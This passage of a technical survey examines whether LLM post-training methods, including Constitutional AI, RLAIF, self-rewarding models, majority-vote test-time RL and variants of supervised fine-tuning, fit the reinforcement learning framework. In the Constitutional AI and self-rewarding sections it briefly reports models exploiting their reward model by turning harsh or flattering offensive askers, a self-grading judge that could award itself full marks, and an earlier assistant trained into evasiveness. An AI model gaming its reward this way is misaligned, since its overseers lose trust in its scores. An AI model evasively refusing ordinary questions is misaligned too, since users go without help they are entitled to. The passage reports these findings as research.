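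If this is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is no easier than writing. The later version reports two such tests. For two-word summaries, online training raised the score only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary the model never saw, and online training changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352. Reward models much smaller than the writing model also picked the best of several summaries about as well as larger ones, which fits the idea that judging is simple.

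The ROUGE-L test seems the weaker of the two. A reward model can't measure overlap with a text it has never seen, so its rankings would probably be inaccurate, and training on inaccurate rankings would not help under any of the theories. The evidence also comes from one task and fairly small models. Still, only this hypothesis predicted both failures.

The information argument applies only while the human data stay fixed. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses the case where an annotator labels new samples from the updated model in every round. It proves a lower bound for any learner limited to comparisons between the base model's samples, and finds an exponential separation between such learners and on-policy learning. OpenAI collected some on-policy comparisons for InstructGPT, using samples from models already trained with PPO.

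Online training can also do worse than offline training. *CroCo* (2026), a paper on preference training across languages, compared online and offline DPO on Danish tasks, using a 9-billion-parameter model and an external reward model. Offline DPO gained about 0.6 over the baseline by step 200 and kept that gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline throughout. The paper attributes the difference to online training continually optimising against the reward model's biases, whereas offline DPO used the same reward model only once, to label a fixed dataset.

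## Constitutional AI and self-rewarding models

The comparisons that RLHF depends on do not have to come from people. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without human labels for harmfulness. The only human input on harmfulness was a "constitution" of 16 short principles and some worked examples for the prompts. Anthropic's earlier assistant had learned to dodge sensitive questions because crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers in their comparisons. Anthropic wanted the new assistant to explain its refusals.

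### Revising answers without a score

Training starts with a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and a language model added about 140,000 more. The helpful model answers each prompt, then goes through four rounds of criticising its answer against a randomly drawn principle and rewriting it. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommends an app, then notes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and finally advises against breaking in. SFT then trains a pretrained model on all the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

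This phase is SFT on text that another model wrote with a longer prompt. Nothing scores the answers, and every revision has a weight of 1, so a clumsy revision counts as much as a good one. The critique is feedback in the everyday sense, but it affects training only by changing what the helpful model writes next. The objective claim fails because there is no reward to reverse. Different principles would produce a different model, but so would different human writers in ordinary SFT.

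On average, a preference model trained on human comparisons rated each round of revisions as more harmless but less helpful than the last. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised about as well without them.

### Reinforcement learning from AI preferences

In the reinforcement learning phase, the fine-tuned model writes two answers, A and B, to each prompt. A separate language model, the feedback model, reads both answers along with a principle for choosing between them. The probabilities it gives to A and B, for instance 70% and 30%, become the label. Anthropic mixed 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, fitted a reward model to the mixture, and trained the policy against it. Bai and colleagues describe the steps after labeling as "exactly the same as RLHF".

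*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, expresses the change as a substitution of one probability for another:

$$P_{\text{human}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) \;\longrightarrow\; P_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x).$$

The states, actions and transitions stay the same, and all three claims hold, as they do for RLHF.

The harm from replacing human labels with AI labels depends on the kind of errors the AI makes. Suppose people prefer one answer 80% of the time, a reward gap of 1.39. If an AI reproduces their choices but flips a random fifth of them, that answer wins 68% of the comparisons, and the gap shrinks to 0.75. The two answers are still ranked correctly, and a smaller $\beta$ can make up for much of the reduced gap. But if the AI favours whichever answer is longer, extra labels only reinforce that bias in the reward model.

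Overconfident labels cause a different problem. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the trained assistant gave more extreme answers. The Bradley–Terry formula suggests this is because a 99% label corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6, which at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of the preferred response by about $10^{20}$. Anthropic restricted these labels to between 40% and 60%, which caps the gap at 0.41 and the factor at about 58.

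Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels, and it was almost never evasive. Part of this advantage may come from better instructions rather than from AI judgment. The evaluators were told to prefer an explanation to an evasion, while the human labels were collected earlier, when workers just picked the more harmless answer. With too much training, the assistant exploited the reward model by becoming harsh or by telling people who asked offensive questions that they were valued and cared for.

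### A direct comparison with RLHF

To isolate the effect of the labels, one has to keep everything else the same. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, did this at Google for three tasks. On the same pairs of answers, they trained one reward model with the original human labels and one with labels from PaLM 2 Large. The labeler saw every pair in both orders, since language models often favour an answer for its position. The policies started from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, a much smaller model, and learned by REINFORCE with a baseline. People then judged the outputs:

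| | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | Beats SFT 71% of the time | Beats SFT 63% of the time | 88% harmless |
| RLHF | Beats SFT 73% of the time | Beats SFT 64% of the time | 76% harmless |
| SFT | – | – | 64% harmless |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 52% | – |

The advantage in harmlessness is statistically significant, but the differences in the first two columns are not. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

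With the best prompt, the labeler agreed with people about summaries 78% of the time, while people agree with each other 73–77% of the time. This comparison makes the labeler look better than it is, because the 78% comes only from pairs on which the human annotator was highly confident. PaLM 2 Extra-Small was a much worse labeler, agreeing with people on only 62.7% of the pairs, yet the policy trained on its labels still beat SFT 68% of the time. This would make sense if many of the labeler's errors were random.

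Lee and colleagues also tried a version without a reward model, in which the labeler rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. For summaries, with the small labeler, this version beat the one with a reward model 60% of the time. One likely reason is that a reward model learns from the initial policy's answers and becomes outdated as the policy changes. For helpful dialogue, the labeler and the initial policy were the same model, and the trained policy beat the initial one 66% of the time. This is self-improvement, but the labeler stayed frozen, so the reward was still a fixed function.

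### A judge that changes along with the policy

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) let the judge change too. They produced a model called M1 by fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of answering prompts and 1,630 model-written examples of grading answers, which they kept because the grades agreed with human rankings. M1 answered each new prompt four times and graded every answer on a five-point scale. The highest-graded and lowest-graded answers formed a pair, and DPO on 3,964 such pairs produced M2. M2 then generated and graded the answers for another 6,942 pairs, which were used to train M3.

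| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average length of answers, relative to M1 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Accuracy on grade-school mathematics | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The most interesting result is that the judge improved without any new grading examples. But its 3-point gain is small compared with the effect of the human rankings, which had raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7% before self-training began. The win rates are hard to interpret because the answers more than doubled in length, and automatic judges tend to score long answers higher. Human raters in a blind evaluation also preferred the later models, but the raters were the researchers themselves and they covered only 50 prompts. Yuan and colleagues ran only three iterations and expect the effect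 to level off.

Wang and colleagues describe a concern that if a judge stops improving, its feedback will become less and less useful and encourage reward hacking. A later method, Meta-Rewarding, therefore has the model grade its own judgments and trains it on the results. This may produce a better judge, but the new grades come from the same model, so the same problem applies to them.

### What happens to the objective

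In RLHF, the score $r(x,y)$ stays fixed while the weights change. If a model grades itself, the score depends on the weights too, and the gradient of the expected score gains a term:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r_\theta(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\,r_\theta(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\,\nabla r_\theta(x,y)\,].$$

The first term on the right is the usual policy gradient, and the added term pushes the judge to give higher scores. A model trained with both terms could maximize its reward by giving every answer full marks, without improving any of them.

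Yuan and colleagues avoid this by recording all the grades before each round of training, which keeps the reward constant only within a round. M2 trains on M1's grades and M3 on M2's, so each round has its own objective, and these objectives may not agree. M3 could even score worse than M1 if M1 graded both. The average grade can't show whether the model is improving, since a 4 from M2 need not mean the same as a 4 from M1. Measuring improvement requires an outside measure, such as the human rankings.

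| | Constitutional AI, revisions | Constitutional AI, AI preferences | Self-rewarding models |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the text so far | As in RLHF | The prompt |
| Action | A token | As in RLHF | A response |
| Transition | Append the token | As in RLHF | None |
| Source of the reward | None | A network fitted to AI and human comparisons | Grades from the model at the start of the round |
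| Source of the data | A helpful model's revisions | Recent samples from the policy | The best and worst of four answers from the same model |
| Main assumptions | The revisions are better than the first answers | AI labels can stand in for human ones; the reward model stays accurate | The grades are constant within a round and do not get worse between rounds |

For self-rewarding models, the objective claim therefore holds for at most a single round, and only in the same weak form as for DPO. The update claim fails for both.

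### Majority votes and confidence

A model can also produce a reward without grading anything. In test-time reinforcement learning, which *TTRL* (2025) introduced, the model answers a question $N$ times, and the most common final answer serves as the label. *TTVS* (2026), a later variant, writes the rule for final answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ as

$$y^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a), \qquad r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i = y^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

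The method trains on the test questions themselves, though without their answers.

A majority vote can be wrong because it has too few samples or because the model favors a wrong answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A vote of five samples picks the right answer 68% of the time, and a vote of 101 picks it about 98% of the time. If the model is right 40% of the time, the figures are 32% and 2%, so adding samples makes the vote less accurate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish sampling error from this bias in the majority. They point out that detecting the bias generally requires outside supervision, since the votes look the same whether the majority is right or wrong. Their method therefore deals only with sampling error. It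 matched or beat the strongest comparable method in 24 of 30 tests.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on the majority vote drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, so if that answer is wrong, the probability of the right one falls to 0. The paper also reports an experiment in which performance collapsed as training continued. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise shows a popular wrong answer gaining votes from round to round. It breaks this cycle by having a tool check the answers, which brings in outside information.

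*TTRL* reports that the trained model can beat the majority vote of the original one, which would be impossible if training on one question had no effect on the others. The likely reason is that all questions share the same weights, so what the model learns on questions with a correct majority can change the majority in later votes on other questions. A wrong label also does less damage than it seems to. If a wrong answer wins with 20% of the votes and all the other answers are wrong too, 80% of the samples still get the correct reward of 0. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors across a whole batch of questions share a common component, since errors that push the weights in unrelated directions would largely cancel out.

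Voting requires short answers that a program can compare. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it also discards much of the information in the samples, since a vote of 51 to 49 produces the same label as a unanimous one. Confidence rewards don't require short answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes several, none of which uses a known correct answer. Intuitor measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the response. EM-RL rewards low entropy, meaning low uncertainty about the next token. EMPO groups answers by meaning and rewards those in large groups.

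*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared majority voting with four confidence rewards on a model of 1.7 billion parameters and found that such rewards eventually lead to collapse, regardless of the training settings. The reward's formula largely determines the form the collapse takes. A reward for the total probability of a response favours short ones, because five tokens with a probability of 90% each have a joint probability of 59%, while ten have 35%. A reward for low average entropy favours repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting and Intuitor's measure lasted longest, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. However, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that on programming problems, Intuitor's measure kept rising while performance degraded. A KL penalty slowed but did not fully prevent the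 decline, and sampling more answers per problem only made the measure rise faster.

The extra gradient term is harmless for some of these rewards. If the reward is $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the term is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

When the vote is very large, the expected reward is the probability of the model's most common answer. Training in these cases does raise a definite quantity, but one that measures how much the model agrees with itself. The reward still depends on the weights, so the objective claim fails. The update claim can still hold, because *TTRL* uses gradient ascent on the model's own samples.

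### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) examines why agreeing with itself would make a model more accurate. It starts from the data processing inequality, which implies that a model can't create information by processing its own outputs. The model may still contain knowledge that is hard to extract. It can easily compute the probability of a given response, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method.

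For example, suppose a model begins its response with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Two equally likely continuations can follow A, but only one can follow B. The response that begins with B is the most probable, at 40%, since the other two have 30% each. A program that always picks the most likely next token would choose A and miss the most probable response.

Huang and colleagues call it sharpening when training moves probability towards the responses that the model itself rates highest. In their main case, the reward is $\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training. Freezing the copy fixes the reward in advance, so the objective claim holds. One way to train is to sample many responses, keep the most probable one, and run SFT on it. Another is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, whose optimum follows from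 the formula for $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}.$$

Either way, the learner must first find the best response. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples this takes grows in proportion to the average of $1/\pi_{\text{base}}(y^* \mid x)$, where $y^*$ is the most probable response. If that response turns up once in a thousand attempts, the average is 1,000. The SFT method comes close to this limit, and reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can sometimes need fewer samples. In experiments without training, choosing the most probable of 50 samples often gave better results than picking the most likely token at each step.

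*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) studies the optimum, the "power distribution" $\pi_{\text{base}}^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha = 1 + 1/\beta$, rescaled to add up to 1. This differs from the common practice of lowering the temperature, which raises each token's probability to a power separately. In the example with A and B, at $\alpha = 4$, the model starts with A 84% of the time with a lower temperature but only 39% of the time under the power distribution, because the power distribution also depends on the probabilities of what comes after the first token.

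Whether sharpening improves accuracy depends on which responses the model finds probable. For any measure of quality $r^*$, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, Tomihari and Sato prove that

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\alpha}[r^*(x,y)] = \mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_\alpha}\big(r^*(x,y),\, \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Accuracy rises as long as correct responses have a higher log-probability, on average, than wrong ones. The covariance can change sign along the way. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the correct answer 35% of the time, and 25 other wrong answers 1% of the time each:

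| $\alpha$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading wrong answer | 40% | 56% | 63% | 74% | 89% |
| Correct answer | 35% | 43% | 37% | 26% | 11% |

At first the rare errors disappear, and the correct answer becomes more likely. Probability then shifts between the two leading answers, from the correct one to the wrong one. Accuracy therefore rises and then collapses, while the model's confidence keeps increasing.

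With a frozen base model, $\alpha$ never exceeds $1 + 1/\beta$, so a developer can stop in time. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case in which the newest model replaces the base model after every round, both in the reward and in the KL penalty. The penalty then limits how far the model moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total. The exponents multiply, so at $\beta = 1$, $\alpha$ doubles each round. The columns of the table show the model after zero to four rounds.

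Fu and colleagues prove that the effect of a poor starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds, but the guarantee concerns the probability of the model's most likely response. A model that gives the same wrong answer 89% of the time therefore counts as a success. The proof also assumes that this response stays clearly more likely than any other in every round. Its reward is the log-probability of a response, while Yuan and colleagues used written grades, which may contain different information.

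Tomihari and Sato tested the power distribution with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on 500 competition problems. Ordinary sampling solved 50.8% of them, and sampling from an approximate power distribution at $\alpha = 4$ solved 71.4%. Power sampling is slow, so they trained the model by SFT on power samples for 500 other problems. The trained model solved 64.3%, or 72.2% at a lower temperature. But the original model already reached 68.3% at that temperature, so most of the improvement did not require SFT. With a randomly initialised model, power sampling still raised the log-probability, but accuracy stayed at zero.

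So sharpening can make a good but rare response common and save computation when the model answers, but it can't supply facts the model lacks or distinguish a correct majority answer from a wrong one. This limit applies to training that uses only the model and a set of prompts. It doesn't apply to Constitutional AI in the same way, because the principles add outside information, even if they fill only a page or so.

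### How much better do models judge than they write?

A model's own judgment is useful for training only if it contains information that the model's answers don't. Measuring the generation-verification gap, the difference between how well a model produces answers and how well it judges them, takes care because guessing helps more in judging. A random yes or no is right half the time, while a random name is almost never right. If a model answers 10% of questions correctly, a verifier that rejects every answer is right about 90% of the time but never identifies a correct one. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) therefore subtracts the score of such a constant strategy in its main measure.

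Davidson and colleagues fine-tuned eight models from four families on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. In every family, the models learned to recognise a fact before they could state it. When training continued on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to state it before they lost the ability to recognise it. Tests of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers showed a similar gap between recognising and stating facts, which appeared where the training data probably covered a subject only moderately well. When the researchers changed a fact, the fine-tuned models switched to the new answer but still accepted the old one, which would make a model a poor source of rewards.

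Small models can be bad judges of mathematical solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three Qwen2.5 models judge another model's solutions. They were right 45.6%, 59.8% and 64.5% of the time, in order of size. Training the models to solve problems with reinforcement learning changed these figures by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points, so learning to solve problems better did not reliably make them better judges.

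Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much a model can gain from its own judgments alone. Their puzzles describe people who either always lie or always tell the truth, and the task is to work out who is who. The model solves each puzzle several times and judges each solution repeatedly. Solutions on which its judgments mostly agree then form pairs for DPO. For Gemma 3 4B, accuracy changed as follows:

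| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One round of self-judgment | 40.7% |
| With self-generated feedback and revision | 42.2% |
| Three rounds, best setting | 44.1% |
| Easy puzzles first, then harder ones | 44.8% |
| True labels instead of self-judgment | 53.3% |

Most of the gain came in the first round. A second round reached 43.3%, and a third ended between 40.4% and 44.1%, depending on how much agreement Qi and colleagues required between judgments. In the worst of these settings, the third round erased the gain of the second. With true labels, the second round reached 53.2%. Model size mattered a great deal. A 1-billion-parameter model improved only from 7.8% to 8.4%, while a 12-billion-parameter model reached 52.8% with feedback and revision, compared with 53.6% with true labels. A strong model can therefore nearly replace true labels on puzzles of this kind. On more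 general reasoning tasks, the gains were modest, and performance sometimes fell.

### Training the judge instead

If poor judgment limits self-training, one could train the judgment directly. Chen and colleagues did this with the three Qwen2.5 models. One copy of each learned to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. Another copy also produced solutions, but was rewarded only for correctly judging whether they were right. The judging copies still became better at solving problems. Averaged over six benchmarks, they solved 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% of the problems, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for the copies trained to solve. They also wrote much less. The largest used about 1,150 tokens per problem, compared with almost 4,460 for its counterpart. Chen and colleagues think a model that can recognise a wrong solution does less pointless checking. Alternating between the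 two kinds of training worked better than training on solving alone.

These results are a good reason to teach models to check their work, but they don't show that a model can work without outside information. The state was a problem with a proposed solution, the action was a verdict on that solution, and the reward depended on whether the verdict was correct. A program determined this by comparing the solution with a reference answer. All three claims hold for this training because the reward does not depend on the model's weights.

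## Supervised fine-tuning on written examples

Unlike nearly all the methods so far, plain SFT involves no judgment of the model's own answers, because people or a stronger model write the answers used for training. Still, several papers from 2025 describe SFT as a special case of reinforcement learning and use that description to derive improved versions of it.

### Rewriting imitation as a policy gradient

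For a prompt $x$ with a written answer $y^*$, SFT follows the gradient $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derive the REINFORCE form of SFT that Jiang and colleagues also use. They write the gradient as a sum over all possible responses, with an indicator that removes every term except the written answer, and then multiply and divide each term by the model's probability:

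$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \mathbf{1}[y = y^*]\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for reproducing the written answer exactly and 0 for anything else, weighted by $1/\pi_\theta$. A written answer with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 100 but appears in only one sample in 100.

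The identity requires the written answer to have a non-zero probability. Language models meet this condition because they give every token some probability, but the probability of a whole answer can be very small. If each token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003, so a model that actually learned from its own samples would need about 38,000 attempts on average to produce it once.

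The "reward" also adds no information beyond the dataset, because it is computed from the written answer. An equally correct answer worded differently earns 0. *GFT* (2026), which derives the same identity, calls SFT a "degenerate RL setting". The idea is older than language model fine-tuning. *SQIL* (2019) trained agents with a reward of 1 on demonstrations and 0 everywhere else, but unlike a model in SFT, those agents chose their own actions during training.

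### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu and colleagues argue that the weight of $1/\pi_\theta$ produces very large gradients on unlikely answers and makes the model overfit them. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels this weight by multiplying the SFT loss by $\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, held constant when taking the gradient. Since $\pi\, \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$, training then follows the gradient of the written answer's probability instead of its log-probability, which is the policy gradient for the exact-match reward.

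The diagnosis seems doubtful, because SFT never draws the samples in the identity and so isn't affected by their variance. Its gradient isn't especially large either. In the toy model with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the derivative of $\log p$ is $1-p$, which is 0.99 at $p = 0.01$ and never exceeds 1. The DFT update is $p(1-p)$, or 0.0099. So DFT mainly makes the model learn much more slowly from anything to which it assigns low probability.

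Under the identity, a whole answer would be weighted by its probability, which is close to zero. Wu and colleagues therefore weight each token by its own probability, a change that does not follow from the identity. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks. It scored 15.9% before training, 15.8% after training with whole-answer weights, and 31.6% after training with token weights.

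Token-level DFT beat SFT on all five models in the main experiment:

| Average accuracy in mathematics | Before | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |

DFT also helped with programming. On HumanEval, a set of coding problems, it raised the score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 62.2% to 67.7%, while SFT lowered it to 54.9%. But on factual questions from Natural Questions, SFT improved accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, and DFT reduced it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues explain that DFT reinforces outputs to which the model already assigns high probability, which resembles sharpening. After DFT, more token probabilities are very high or very low, and the tokens with the lowest probabilities are mainly punctuation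 and connecting words.

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a similar weakness in medicine. With 10,000 exam questions, DFT lowered Llama 2 7B's score from 31.4% to 29.2%, while SFT raised it to 33.4%. They attribute this to drift, in which tokens that become more probable also gain weight, so the model concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. Adding a KL penalty to DFT raised the score to 42.0%, although the same penalty did not improve SFT. With 100,000 questions, DFT without the penalty reached 38.1% and beat SFT's 35.7%, so DFT is not simply unable to teach facts.

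Describing SFT as reinforcement learning evidently doesn't determine which examples deserve more weight, since the same description has also led to nearly the opposite of DFT. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats SFT as a policy gradient with a constant reward of 1 and a baseline of 0, and replaces that baseline with the model's success rate. A question that the model gets right 10% of the time receives a weight of 0.9, and one that it gets right 90% of the time receives 0.1. This favours questions the model usually gets wrong, while DFT favours what the model already finds likely. A baseline leaves the average update unchanged only if the model samples its own answers. SFT uses written answers instead, so the new baseline changes what the model learns.

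### A lower bound on expected reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start from a different place. Someone has collected texts from a source $\mu$, such as a group of writers or another model, and kept only the good ones. Let $R(y)$ be 1 for texts that pass this filter and 0 for the rest. The expected reward of the model in training is

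$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \mu(y)\, \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\, R(y).$$

For any positive number $u$, $u \geq 1 + \log u$, with equality only at $u = 1$. Applying this to the ratio gives

$$J(\theta) \;\geq\; \sum_y \mu(y)\, R(y) \Big[1 + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\Big] = s\Big(1 + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim D^+}\Big[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\Big]\Big),$$

where $s$ is the share of texts that passed and $D^+$ is the set of those texts. Training can change only $\mathbb{E}_{D^+}[\log \pi_\theta(y)]$, which is the SFT objective. SFT on filtered data therefore raises a lower bound on expected reward. Qin and Springenberg point out that this connection was already known in reinforcement learning research.

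Suppose there is one right answer and the source gives it 20% of the time:

| The model's success rate | 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 6% | 20% | 34% | 48% | 52% |

When the model matches the source, the bound equals the expected reward and has the same gradient, so the first SFT step from there has the same direction as a policy gradient step. The bound then becomes looser as the model moves away from the source. If the model starts far from the source, as it usually does when people write answers that the model could hardly have produced, the bound may be uninformative. For example, if the source is right half the time and the model is right 1% of the time, the lower bound on expected reward is −1.46, which is uninformative because rewards are never negative.

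The argument also depends on the filter. If a company trains on every transcript it has, every text counts as a success, so $R$ and the expected reward are always 1 whatever the model does, and SFT raises a bound on a quantity that cannot change.

Even with a filter, maximising the bound can give the wrong policy. Qin and Springenberg give an example with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right lever always does. If the source pulls each lever equally often, a third of the successful pulls are of the left lever. SFT reproduces this proportion, so its expected reward is 0.83, whereas always pulling the right lever would give 1.

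Their remedy, importance-weighted SFT, introduces an auxiliary distribution $q$ and applies the same inequality to $\pi_\theta/q$:

$$J(\theta) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\Big[\frac{q(y)}{\mu(y)}\, R(y) \log \pi_\theta(y)\Big] + \text{constant}.$$

This bound is exact when $q$ equals the current model. In the lever example, once the model pulls left a third of the time, successful left pulls get a weight of 2/3 and successful right pulls get 4/3. The model then moves towards pulling left 20% of the time, just as it would if it had collected and filtered new samples. Repeating this drives the probability of pulling left to zero.

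In practice, $q$ is a slightly older copy of the model. To keep the weights of long answers from becoming extreme, Qin and Springenberg clip the ratio for each token to between 0.2 and 1.8, then clip the total. Their model solved 66.7% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 64.1% of the science questions in GPQA, more than SFT achieved on the same data. When Wu and colleagues compared the two methods on their five models, DFT scored 1.3 to 4.2 points higher on four and 2.5 points lower on Qwen2.5-Math 7B.

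### Inferring a reward from the examples

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that, with a discount factor of 1, the SFT objective equals a special case of IQ-Learn, an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. The proof treats the logits as a Q-function, and the values of successive states cancel when summed over the text. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends this special case with a term that links the values of successive states, and reports more diverse outputs than with plain SFT. A reward recovered this way can score individual tokens, as DPO's implicit reward does. But every language model is optimal for some reward, so the existence of such a reward doesn't support the objective claim.

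The descriptions compare as follows:

| | SFT | DFT | Importance-weighted SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the written answer so far | As in SFT | The prompt |
| Action | The next token | As in SFT | A whole answer |
| Transition | Append the written token, whatever the model would have chosen | As in SFT | None |
| Source of the reward | None | A match with the written token | The filter |
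| Source of the data | People or another model | As in SFT | The texts that passed the filter |
| Main assumptions | The examples are worth copying | The model already finds the important tokens likely | The source's probabilities are known; its texts include good answers |

For SFT on a fixed set of examples, only the representation claim holds. DFT meets the objective claim because it maximises the expected number of written tokens that the model would guess correctly from the text before them, and its update is the exact policy gradient for that quantity. However, it converts a supervised loss into a reward, which Barto and Dietterich saw little reason to do. Importance-weighted SFT has the strongest case of the three for being described as reinforcement learning, because its reward comes from a filter that could have selected different examples. Its update only approximates a policy gradient,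 since the weights are clipped and the texts are old.

### Does reinforcement learning generalise better?

In SFT, the model's choices never affect what it sees next. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested how the training method affects performance when the task changes. They first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT, then continued with either SFT or PPO, using equal computation. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the directions changed from "north" and "east" to "left" and "right". Other tests changed the city or the colour of the cards.

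| Score in the changed task | Before | More SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, new values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, new values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, new directions, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, new directions, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card game, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

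The model could probably still navigate when its score fell from 80.8% to 1.3%. Every training prompt had stated the same rule, so the model could ignore it and keep answering "north". *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) supports this explanation. When the examples included varied prompts and worked reasoning, SFT matched or exceeded reinforcement learning on the paper's decision-making tasks.

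Besides using a different update, PPO let the model revise its answer after feedback from a verifier, while the SFT examples were single expert answers. In the text version of the card game, PPO improved the score under new card values by 6 points with ten rounds of verification, but by only 0.5 with one. When Chu and colleagues left out the initial round of SFT, every PPO run failed because the model's rambling answers couldn't be scored.

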